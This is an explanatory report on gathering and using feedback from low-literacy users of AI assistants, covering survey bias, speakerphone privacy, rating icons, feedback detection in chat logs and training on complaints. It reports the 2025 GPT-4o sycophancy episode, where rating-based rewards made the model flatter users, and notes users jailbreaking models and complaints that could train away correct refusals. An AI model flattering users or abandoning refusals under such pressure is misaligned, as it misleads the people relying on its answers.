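People may criticize more freely after hearing someone like them do so, an influence known as social proof. *You Can Always Do Better!* (Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues, 2018) tested its effect on response bias. A farm service could use social proof by playing a message from another farmer who found the assistant hard to follow, then asking the user what she would change.

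She may simply repeat the criticism, which would replace one bias with another. Other people's opinions can shift online ratings in either direction. In an experiment on a news site, described in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, positive social influence made further positive ratings 32% more likely, while users tended to correct ratings that the researchers had pushed down. Di Lizia (2024), in *Social Influence in Online Reviews*, found the opposite pattern on the gaming platform Steam, where reviewers became more negative when they saw a lower average rating but didn't respond to a higher one. Neither setting involved an interviewer whom people might want to please, so these studies can't be used to predict what a farmer would do. They suggest that a team should test the effect of a sample criticism before relying on it.

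As a safeguard, the team could choose a sample criticism unrelated to the suspected fault. If the recorded farmer complains that the voice speaks too fast and the listener then says that her dose was too weak, she can't have copied the complaint. The team could also play the message to a random half of users and compare the two groups, but it shouldn't combine their ratings into one satisfaction score.

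### Human and automated interviewers

Maurya's survey in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar compared six formats. Women answered more questions from an automated voice than from a local volunteer.

| Format | Volunteers | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer reading from paper | 4 | 60 | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 4 | 60 | 51% |
| Automated voice on a web page | 3 | 45 | 68% |
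| Automated voice by phone | 4 | 60 | 74% |
| Phone agent with respectful, adaptive wording | 3 | 45 | 83% |
| Same agent with more local and humanlike speech | 3 | 45 | 89% |

Local community health workers helped choose the voice and forms of address for the last two agents. The first of these spoke slowly, reassured women who hesitated, and reminded them they could skip any question. The second also used a gender-matched voice, more local dialect and listening sounds such as "hmm."

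There was no statistically significant difference between these two agents, between the volunteer and the web form, or between the two plain automated voices. Using an automated voice and making it respectful and patient brought clearer gains. A service could therefore probably leave out the "hmm" without losing many answers. That would also make the agent seem less human, which matters because Maurya didn't tell the women that they were talking to AI. A service that is open about this may get different results.

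Besides lacking random assignment, the comparison has a more basic weakness in that each volunteer used only one format, so a difference between volunteers or villages could look like a difference between formats. Volunteers who used the same format got similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but with only three or four volunteers per format, this check could easily miss real differences.

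Maurya didn't check whether the answers were true and warns that a higher completion rate need not mean better data. A warm, patient voice might keep a woman on the phone but also lead her to give answers meant to please it. A follow-up study could compare some answers with facts that researchers can check, such as whether a woman had used the service she praised.

Question order probably mattered too. All 315 women answered the first question, which asked their age, but only 27% answered the last, which asked who decides whether they will have another child. The questions became more sensitive as the survey went on, so the drop could reflect fatigue, embarrassment or both. Either way, a service with one important question to ask about a wrong answer should ask it first.

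Local interviewers may work better for some topics than for others. In Bangalore, drivers were less inclined to flatter a local woman than a foreigner with a translator, but in Maurya's survey in Bihar, women answered the fewest questions when a local volunteer read them aloud. A driver has little reason to hide his opinion of a video player from someone local, while a woman may not want a neighbor to know about her contraception. A local person may therefore be the better choice for asking about a pesticide dose, and an automated voice for asking about a health worker's behavior or a private medical problem.

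### People listening in

An automated voice gives little privacy if the phone is on speaker. In *Hello, Can You Hear Me?*, Alvi, Barooah and colleagues (2022) studied phone surveys of 627 women in Gujarat, India, and 759 women and men in Dang, Nepal. In the first round, 65% of the Indian women had the phone on speaker at some point, as did 61% of the women and 59% of the men in Nepal. A women's trade union in Gujarat had warned the researchers that husbands or in-laws often asked women to put calls on speaker.

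Because asking "Is anyone listening?" could arouse suspicion, the interviewers mentioned trouble with the connection and asked whether the phone was on speaker. They added that this was fine but they might need to adjust a setting. If the phone was on speaker, they skipped the questions about conflict at home.

In Gujarat, women interviewed on speakerphone were about 12 percentage points less likely to say that they alone decided how to spend their own earnings. In Nepal, men on speakerphone were 21 points more likely to say this, and there was no clear effect for women. Both shifts fit the idea that people give socially expected answers when relatives can hear.

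Another explanation is that women whose husbands insist on speakerphone really do have less say over money. Alvi and colleagues compared people with similar education, age, caste and other traits, but they couldn't measure everything about a marriage. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect real differences between households rather than a change in what women were willing to say.

Using the speaker made almost no difference to answers about how households had coped with lost income, such as by spending savings or borrowing. This supports asking for facts, at least when the facts don't embarrass anyone. Questions about a dose may usually be safe to ask in front of relatives, but perhaps not ones that could embarrass them, such as "Did your husband measure it correctly?"

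Women were less likely to use speakerphone when the same interviewer called in both rounds, by 28 percentage points in Gujarat. Women in Gujarat were also more likely to use it if a relative had picked up the phone. A service could assign each user a regular caller, who would ask for a better time if somebody else answers. Alvi and colleagues recommend noting whether respondents use speakerphone and writing every question on the assumption that others can hear it.

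If the user answers by pressing a key, people nearby can't hear the answer, but they can still hear the question. Survey guidance from the University of Michigan describes a fuller solution, used in a study of caste attitudes in rural India. Respondents listened through headphones, marked simple shapes on an answer sheet, and put the sheet in a locked ballot box. An AI service could do something similar at a village meeting. In ordinary use, it can't rely on software to detect whether someone else is listening. Digital Green's recordings often contain a second voice, but a mother-in-law who listens silently can't be heard on a recording.

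### Text, pictures and speech

Users must be able to operate a feedback interface before they can give an opinion through it. In *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues (2011) asked 58 adults from Bangalore slums, who could read isolated words at most, to send 400 rupees to a sibling by phone. Each tried one of three interfaces without training, though an experimenter encouraged or reminded those who got stuck.

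| Interface | Finished the task | Average time | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text menu | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Spoken menu | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Pictures with recorded voice | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

The times and prompts cover only people who finished the task. People who used pictures hesitated because they feared that pressing a key would break the phone, while those who used the spoken menu found talking natural. But some people didn't understand banking terms, and others thought the recording was a person and kept saying things like "What, Sir?" All seven people who had used voice menus before finished the task, compared with six of the other 11.

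The comparison favored both successful interfaces in some ways. An experimenter secretly operated the spoken menu, so there were no speech recognition errors. The people who used pictures first watched a video about mobile banking, while the others only heard an explanation. Today's assistants can respond sensibly to "What, Sir?", so the gap between speech and pictures may be smaller now. The result for text is harder to attribute to these factors, and it suggests that a written form would get almost no feedback from these users.

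Medhi and colleagues also tested 13 literate health workers and hospital staff, who entered patient data after training. They made errors in 4.2% of entries on electronic forms and 4.5% by text message, but only 0.45% when they dictated the data to a live operator. Workers like these may pass on complaints for people who can't read, so taking reports by phone through a live operator could make them more accurate even when the caller reads well. An operator can also take down details that don't fit a form and ask follow-up questions when a report is vague.

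People may not understand pictures without a spoken explanation. *Optimal Audio-Visual Representations for Illiterate Users of Computers* (Medhi, Prasad and Toyama, 2007) tested how well 200 people identified 13 health symptoms shown as text, drawings, photographs, animations or videos, with or without a recorded voice. Without the voice, people identified an average of 2.65 symptoms from text, 5.95 from drawings and 7.35 from animations. With the voice, the averages for all five formats were between 9.3 and 9.75, so the format made little difference.

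The scores with voice are probably too high, because some people repeated a word such as "lockjaw" without knowing what it meant. If an assistant asks the farmer to repeat a dose, she could also do so without understanding it. Asking her to show a relative or field worker how much she would pour is a better test.

The picture study also shows why users should help design the images. The researchers imagined "weakness" as a dizzy man holding his head. But when asked to act it out or pose a paper doll, 20 local people showed pain in the arms and legs, perhaps because they did hard physical work.

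People asked which interface they like also favor speech and pictures, but this evidence is weaker. Medhi, Sagar and Toyama (2007), in *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semiliterate Users*, report a strong preference for text-free designs. R, Voora and colleagues (2025), in *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*, had 15 low-income people in India try two sources of information about welfare schemes, a form-based government app called myScheme and a generative AI voice prototype called Prabodhini. They conclude that Prabodhini better suits how such users think and speak. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), 15 people rated a new app's helpfulness 4.83 out of 5 on average, with researchers translating the questionnaire aloud.

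These opinions may be sincere, but people who know that a team has built something new have a reason to praise it, as the Bangalore experiments showed. Whether a person managed to send 400 rupees is much harder to distort. In one of the app's exercises in the Pakistani study, a participant said that a sample post "looks fake," which suggests that people may find fault more readily when asked to. A farm service could therefore tell users that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes and ask them to help catch one.

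*Exploring the Feasibility of Video Mail for Illiterate Users* reports that 20 people in a Bangalore slum could understand the idea of sending a recorded message, but that the results were mixed. A service that collects spoken complaints should therefore test whether all its users know what to do when a recording asks them to leave a complaint after the tone.

### Smiley faces, stars and thumbs

Users who rate with icons instead of words still have to understand the scale and know what they are rating. In *Yes, no, maybe so*, a study of a maternity care survey in northern India, none of the 12 women who tried the original questions understood the graded answers. Smiley faces, colors, numbers and different words didn't help. When asked whether staff had done everything they could to control her pain, one woman pointed to the saddest face, then explained that she had chosen it because she was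 in pain and that the staff had been supportive.

The farmer could make the same kind of mistake with a thumbs-down, pressing it because caterpillars are eating her crop even though the advice was good. She could also give a thumbs-up because the voice was polite, even if the advice gave the wrong dose. A maintainer who saw only the icon couldn't tell what she meant.

*Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* describes a field experiment in rural Sierra Leone in which most participants had difficulty using a picture of stairs as a scale. Some answered only yes or no, and others pointed to a step that contradicted what they were saying aloud. Negative statements confused them most. *A mixed methods approach to adapting and evaluating the functional assessment* reports that, in tests of a Swahili health questionnaire, some people couldn't tell "a little bit," "somewhat"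 and "quite a bit" apart.

Graded scales can work, however. *Self-report measurement of pain & symptoms in palliative care patients* compared spoken ratings in sub-Saharan Africa with ratings patients gave using faces or their hands. Both methods identified patients with severe pain well, with faces scoring 0.94 and hands 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But these patients were rating their own pain, which a sad face shows directly. Judging a service is harder because the person has to set aside her own feelings and think about what somebody else did. The comparison also relied on spoken ratings, so it would not detect a patient who misunderstood both scales in the same way.

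People may also have to learn what familiar symbols mean. *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers* found that everyone with adequate health literacy understood a picture for fever, while people with less health literacy misread it significantly more often. Many people misread a picture of dizziness that used circles and stars above the head, a convention viewers need to be taught.

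*Scaling the smileys* (2020) notes that app surveys often use smileys, thumbs and stars, and examines how people in six countries interpret the smileys. Its Indian part was in English, so it says little about people who can't read Hindi. A World Bank blog post on survey design says that evidence for visual aids in low-income settings seems limited.

Most of these studies tested faces, steps or drawings, so applying them to stars and thumbs requires some inference. A five-star scale requires the kind of graded judgment that the women in northern India couldn't give. Choosing between thumbs up and thumbs down should be easier, but the user must still recognize the gestures and know that they refer to the answer. Reducing the number of choices may help. Surveyors in IDinsight's *Using the Likert scale to understand open defecation in India* cut their answer options from five to three after similar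 advice from a survey in Madhya Pradesh.

A spoken yes-or-no question is simpler still, but people may agree just to be polite. A question like "Are there more caterpillars than before you sprayed, fewer, or about the same?" is probably better, because no answer is obviously the polite one. If a service uses icons, it should ask some users to explain their choice aloud. In Sierra Leone, spoken explanations showed that some people's ratings didn't match their opinions.

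## What ratings and chat logs capture

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Even people who understand these icons can express very little with them, so researchers have also searched stored chats for complaints that users make in passing.

### Rating buttons

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched. Of these users, 76% had pressed a thumbs button, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. These shares are far too high to represent users in general, because the study recruited partly from forums for AI enthusiasts and asked paid participants about feedback before inviting them. In the logs of the large Chinese assistant, by contrast, users almost never pressed the dislike button.

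The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% had heard anything back from OpenAI.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design of the buttons produces this pattern. One person rates one answer, usually with one press, and can't discuss it with other users or change the rating later. They conclude that the interface encourages little besides quick, individual feedback on performance. The survey fits this argument but doesn't test it, because all the respondents used the same interface. Three-quarters of them were under 35 and 41% had worked with AI or data science tools before, so they may have cared mainly about performance whatever the interface.

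The design limits how users can change a rating, which matters a lot for advice that takes days to prove wrong. The farmer might give a thumbs-up on Monday and then find live caterpillars on Friday, but her approval would stay in the data.

She might also never notice the feedback buttons. Of the 78 respondents who hadn't used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 35% said they didn't know about them, which was the most common reason. All the paid participants reported fluent English, so awareness is probably lower among people who can't read the screen.

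### When ratings reward flattery

In April 2025, users complained online about a ChatGPT update that had made the underlying model, GPT-4o, noticeably more sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

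Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can make training favor flattery over honesty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.58 to 0.48. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings make up more than 40% of the reward, even if users rate both answers exactly as before.

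OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, where the company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial that relies on users' approval is a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to win approval, because the flattery that raises the training reward also raises the trial score.

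OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed, so ratings were probably one cause among several. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A farm service would run a similar risk if it trained its assistant to earn thumbs-ups. Farmers might reward an answer that confirms the dose they already planned, or one that promises a quick cure. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a service can reasonably send answers that get one to an expert. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the dose was right.

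### Complaints inside the conversation

Users who ignore the buttons may still react in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these reactions into five classes. One author read 223 English conversations with at least two user messages each and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the conversations. The examples in the table are invented.

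| Class | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Thank you, that's clear." | 9 |
| Rephrasing | "I mean the caterpillars on my green gram." | 37 |
| Bare statement of error | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Correction | "No, the label says three capfuls." | 18 |
| Request for more | "Is that for a full tank?" | 24 |

All of this counts as implicit feedback, though some of the messages are blunt. Because the log keeps the conversation, a maintainer can find the failed answer even when the user writes only "that's wrong." But the maintainer usually still has to work out what the error was, since only 18 of the 101 included a correction.

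Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model. They describe the classes of feedback in a prompt and instruct the model to copy out any passage in a conversation that contains feedback and name its class. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' first detector flagged 134 passages in the hand-labeled conversations, of which 58 were right, and it never used the class for messages that only point out an error.

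### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of how often users give such feedback range from a few percent to almost 90%. Most of the estimates are based on two public collections of chats. WildChat holds about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M, usually called LMSYS, comes from a site where people try out and compare language models.

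*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used hand labels for every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a newer open model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat.

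| Study | What it counted | Who labeled it | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat conversations with two or more user messages | GPT-4 | 12.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | Messages in those conversations, dissatisfaction only | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS conversations with two or more user messages | A person | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Second user message, LMSYS | People | 58% (43 of 74) |
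| Liu and colleagues | Second user message, WildChat | People | 88% (30 of 34) |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages in WildChat | Open model | 17% negative, 1% positive |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. The 12.8% is a share of 148,715 longer conversations. The same conversations would be about 2% of the whole collection, where most conversations have only one user message. The 12.8% also appears to count conversations twice if they contained both dissatisfaction and satisfaction, because it is the sum of the 9.1% that contained the first and the 3.7% that contained the second.

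The 4.4% also rises when corrected. A user's opening request can't contain feedback on an answer, so if Shi and colleagues' total counts only user messages, leaving out the openings raises the share to 5.8%. In a test, their detector also missed about half of the dissatisfied messages, and 17% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for both errors gives about 10%, much closer to Peng and colleagues' 17%.

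Studies also define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because the first plot didn't fully satisfy the user. Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it contained a clear sign of approval or displeasure. In a sample they checked by hand, about 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions related to the previous answer, and the rest were new requests. Counting those follow-up questions as feedback would raise the share of messages that contain feedback from 18% to about 30%.

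That is still far below 88%, and both figures come from WildChat. The small hand-labeled sample may explain much of the remaining gap, since 34 conversations can easily be unrepresentative. The LMSYS figure from the same study is certainly too high for LMSYS as a whole, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. A service therefore can't treat any of these numbers as a normal complaint rate, but it can compare its own rates over time if it keeps the same unit, definition and detector.

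### What detectors miss

On Liu and colleagues' fully labeled conversations, 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback actually contained feedback (its precision), and it flagged 36% of all the feedback in the conversations (its recall). At these rates, if users leave 100 pieces of feedback, a detector finds 36 of them and wrongly flags about 23 other messages.

The same detector had much higher recall, 69%, on an easier test in which the researchers cut each conversation down to one exchange and the user's reaction to it. A team that tests its detector on short, selected examples may badly overestimate how much it will find in whole conversations.

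GPT-4 did somewhat better for Shi and colleagues, detecting dissatisfaction with 83% precision and 48% recall. Its recall for satisfaction was higher, at 74%. People also seem to find complaints hard to recognize, since trained annotators agreed only moderately about which messages showed dissatisfaction. These detectors are two generations or more behind today's models, which would probably find more. But the annotators' disagreement makes the correct labels uncertain, which limits how far any detector's score can be trusted.

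### Training on what users say

Training models on feedback found in chat logs has had mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 answers that users had praised. With GPT-4 as judge, its answers beat the untrained model's 78% of the time. But a model trained on the same number of random chats won 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from training on any conversations at all.

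Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training models. They took requests whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They then trained small models on each set. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised the Mistral model's score from 5.8 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, but lowered it from 52 to 32 on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users.

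One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which may make it worse at following precise instructions. If this is right, the same training might suit users who give short, vague requests. The researchers didn't test that, and neither benchmark was designed around such users.

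Some of the benefit may also go unmeasured, because AI judges often miss fixes that only user feedback made possible. In their 2026 reply to Liu and colleagues, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that on real conversations, a judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of such cases when a strong model wrote both revisions, and in 54% when a weaker model did. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so some of the drop on WildBench could be a judging error. The size of that error is uncertain, because another AI model classified which revisions had fixed the problem, and its classifications on real conversations agreed poorly with a person's. The reply also tested revisions of single answers, without training any model.

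Other results are more encouraging. Shi and colleagues turned complaints into about 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained on these pairs generally beat the same models trained on a popular dataset of AI judgments, although the margins were often small. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 reactions from WildChat users, and it matched or beat several conventional reward models on some tests. Using it to train a small Llama model raised that model's average score on six benchmarks from 58 to 63.

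Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size and found that the reward model did better when the reactions came from ten times as many people. This gives developers a reason to collect feedback from many people, but it doesn't show that adding low-literacy users would help, because the researchers compared the number of people without considering who they were.

### When the user is wrong

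Users sometimes complain about good answers. Peng and colleagues found users objecting when a model had correctly refused a harmful request, and corrected 572 labels that came from such objections, about 0.3% of their data. A small version of their reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90% of the time with the corrections, compared with 29% without them. A farm assistant that declines to give a dose for a banned pesticide could draw the same kind of complaint, and a few hundred of these could teach it to stop declining.

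Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some LMSYS users were trying to get models to break their safety rules and congratulated the models when it worked.

Other complaints are fair but apply only to the person making them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. In their 2026 paper, an AI model judged that only 48% of the feedback it reviewed should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The farmer may object that an answer assumes a motorized sprayer when she has a hand pump. The answer she gets should change, but changing it for everyone would make it wrong for farmers who have motorized sprayers.

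Users can also be mistaken about the facts. A farmer whose neighbor has always used twice the dose on the label may tell the assistant that its correct figure is too low. A service can use such a message to flag the answer for review, but an expert should check the label before anyone changes the answer or trains a model on the complaint.

### People missing from the logs

WildChat and LMSYS contain typed conversations with people who found an online chatbot and agreed to share what they wrote. WildChat records each user's approximate location and browser language, but the studies above don't report how well those users read, how much schooling they had or whether someone else was typing for them. People who use a voice assistant on a relative's phone are presumably very rare in both collections.

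Researchers narrow the range of users further when they clean the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left non-English conversations out of their evaluation because their annotators couldn't read them. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese, and they dropped requests of fewer than five words, a rule that would exclude "Green gram caterpillar dose." Such filters remove a lot of noise, along with people who write as little as they can.

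None of these studies reports whether its detector works equally well across languages or levels of proficiency, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Language models give worse answers to less fluent requests, as the tests on FABLE showed, and may misread less fluent complaints too. Peng and colleagues' instruction to rely only on strong, explicit evidence could also make a detector miss people who complain indirectly out of politeness. A farmer who writes "maybe I did not understand the amount" may be pointing to a wrong dose, but a detector following that instruction would probably label the message neutral.

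Lower recall in one language would make its speakers look more satisfied than they are. Suppose Hindi and Maithili speakers each leave 100 complaints, and the detector catches 50 of the Hindi ones and 25 of the Maithili ones. The service would see half as many complaints in Maithili as in Hindi and might send its reviewers elsewhere. It could check for this by having native speakers label some conversations in each language. With 50 real complaints per language, a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the check could reveal a large gap but not a small one.

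Voice conversations may contain more feedback than typed ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect this because people give more feedback to an attentive conversation partner, but they studied only text. Any such gain would depend on software that transcribes remarks correctly and identifies the speaker.

Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped a sixth class from an earlier scheme, in which the user ignores an error and carries on, because nobody can recognize this reaction without already knowing that the answer was wrong. In a set of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, annotators had marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of feedback, so at least three-quarters of the errors drew no recognizable complaint. Chatbots were much weaker then, and users may have expected less.

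A user who leaves the chat provides even less information. She may be satisfied or fed up, or she may have lost the connection or had to return a borrowed phone. If the phone is shared, the next person to use the account may look like the same user returning with a new topic.

A service can check whether its users leave more often after wrong answers by having experts review the chats. Suppose experts review 200 chats that ended after one answer and 200 that continued, and find a wrong dose in 30 of the chats that ended and 12 of those that continued. Leaving would then be a useful reason to review an answer sooner, but a poor label for training, since 170 of the 200 people who left had received the right dose.

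## Experiments on making vague complaints usable

A user who says only "that's wrong" gives a maintainer little information. A service can coach the user to say more, or it can collect most of the missing details itself. Experiments so far support the second approach more.

### Four barriers to good feedback

For *Feedback by Design*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Adobe interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gives a poor answer. Eleven used chatbots for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers, retired people and domestic workers, mostly asked for things like medical help or clothing recommendations.

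The researchers analyzed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: stay relevant, be truthful, be clear, and say neither too much nor too little. They found that chatbots and users both broke these rules, and that poor answers led to poor feedback. They describe four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the user's goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat, which throws away the shared context.
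- **Verifiability:** the chatbot makes claims without good evidence, and the user skips checking them.
- **Communication:** the chatbot doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words. One participant said, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives."
- **Informativeness:** the chatbot leaves things out or adds things nobody wanted, and the user replies with too little to act on, such as "try again."

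The 11 experienced users reported most of these barriers. The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, because they didn't realize they could do anything else. One said that ChatGPT had never asked for feedback. If many callers don't know they can report a bad answer, an assistant that tells them so might get more complaints than one with a better form.

### What FeedbackGPT changed

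The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot that looks like ChatGPT but has extra tools for giving feedback. The paper counts six aids but describes seven:

- comments and highlights on particular passages
- undo and redo buttons
- a side conversation, called a huddle, in which the model asks short questions to turn a vague reaction into an instruction
- one-tap shortcuts for common requests
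- suggestions for improving a message before sending it
- a button for asking how the model interpreted the feedback
- a side-by-side view of different answers

Twenty people each wrote two texts, such as a grant proposal for their own neighborhood. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, starting with a randomly chosen system. The model had no access to their personal experiences, so they had to correct and guide it.

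| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clear | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could easily be due to chance. Participants felt that FeedbackGPT helped them express themselves, but they still sent messages like "Need one more version." Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, which the software added to users' messages. Participants rated the finished texts about equally good with both systems. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

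Highlighting seems the most useful for people who struggle to describe a problem, because it shows where the problem is even if the comment is vague. Participants said the comments and the huddle made their feedback more specific. But they had all seven aids at once, so the test can't show how much each one helped.

These participants barely resemble low-literacy users. The test required fluent English and experience with chatbots, and the median participant had a bachelor's degree. The five inexperienced interviewees had all finished high school, and three had degrees. Most of the aids require reading, although the huddle could work by voice. If educated people with seven aids still wrote unclear feedback, a service for low-literacy users shouldn't depend on coaching them to explain better.

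### How much detail a correction needs

In a 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the value of vague complaints. They took answers to 500 hard questions, many about code, math or logic, and had the model Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each answer. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition.

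The same model wrote three complaints about each error. The most detailed gave the fix ("It should be True, not False"), a vaguer one identified the problem ("Check your if statement"), and the vaguest indicated only that the answer was wrong ("Nope"). A large model, again Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with or without a complaint. A stronger model judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

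| Complaint given to the reviser | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only "wrong" helped about a third as much as explaining how to fix the error. It raised the success rate by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. The researchers tested the two vaguer kinds of complaint on only 400 answers, so the 3-point gain could be chance. Saying only "wrong" may even do harm in some cases. When the error was reversing cause and effect, the large model's success rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6%, but there were only about 100 such answers, so this could also be chance.

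A bare "wrong" can also help a live service find faulty answers, a benefit these figures leave out because the models in the experiment were revising answers the researchers already knew to be faulty. As an example with invented numbers, if 5% of an assistant's answers were wrong, and half of the answers users flagged as wrong really were, a reviewer who opened only flagged answers would find ten times as many errors as one who opened the same number at random.

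Feedback that named the problem but not the solution gave more than half the benefit of the full explanation. This is encouraging because a farmer may know that an amount was wrong without knowing the right one, which an expert can then look up. A bare "wrong" might help a model less with farming questions than with code, because a model can often find a bug by rereading the code but can't learn what a pesticide label says by rereading its own advice.

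The model-written complaints were probably better than real ones. Although the instructions called for short, casual and slightly lazy messages, the model that wrote them had also planted the errors, so it had the exact location of each one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback from 1,000 real English conversations. This feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one, but the judgments of which problems were fixed were much less reliable for the real conversations.

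### From "this thing is lying to me" to a usable report

These results suggest asking the user only for what she alone can provide. The service would save the conversation and ask her to point to the bad part of the answer, or to stop a replay when she hears it. It would then offer a few concrete choices and restate the complaint for her to confirm. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

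Suppose the farmer in Bihar tells the assistant, four days after spraying, "This thing is lying to me." Instead of asking her to explain, the assistant plays the start of the last three questions, since her nephew also uses the phone, and she picks the one about caterpillars. It then replays its answer one sentence at a time until she says "there."

The assistant asks whether the trouble was with the name of the medicine, the amount, the timing or something else, and she says it was the amount. It asks how much she used and what happened to the caterpillars, and her nephew photographs the bottle. When the assistant reads back that she used one capful and all the caterpillars survived, she says that most of them did, not all. The assistant corrects the summary, and she confirms the new version.

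| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint in her own words | Recording of "This thing is lying to me" | User |
| Failed answer | Full conversation from four days ago | System, after the user chose the question |
| Faulty part | "Use one capful in a full tank" | User, by stopping the replay |
| Kind of problem | Amount | User, from four choices |
| Crop and pest | Green gram, caterpillars | System, from the conversation |
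| Product | Photo of the bottle | User, with her nephew's help |
| Dose on the label | Three capfuls in a full tank | System, from the photo, for a reviewer to check |
| Dose she used | One capful | User |
| Result | Most caterpillars alive after four days | User, correcting the system's "all" |
| Confirmation | Yes, after one correction | User |
| Cause of the error | Blank | Nobody yet; the reviewer investigates |

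A maintainer can now find the failed answer and compare it with the label. The recording keeps the word "lying" instead of replacing it with "incorrect dosage," in case she was also complaining about something else, such as a promise that the spray would work.

The sequence of steps has to be short. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a study of a city's 311 chatbot, quotes a resident who asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" The farm assistant should save its report after every step, so a caller who hangs up early still leaves a complaint attached to an answer. It can skip the photo if nobody can take one.

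### Services that help people write complaints

Some services already use AI to help people complain about other organizations. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a chatbot that helps Indian consumers prepare complaint letters and forms. In Australia, a legal service called the National Justice Project runs Hear Me Out, which lets people describe a problem in plain language, suggests where to complain and helps draft the complaint.

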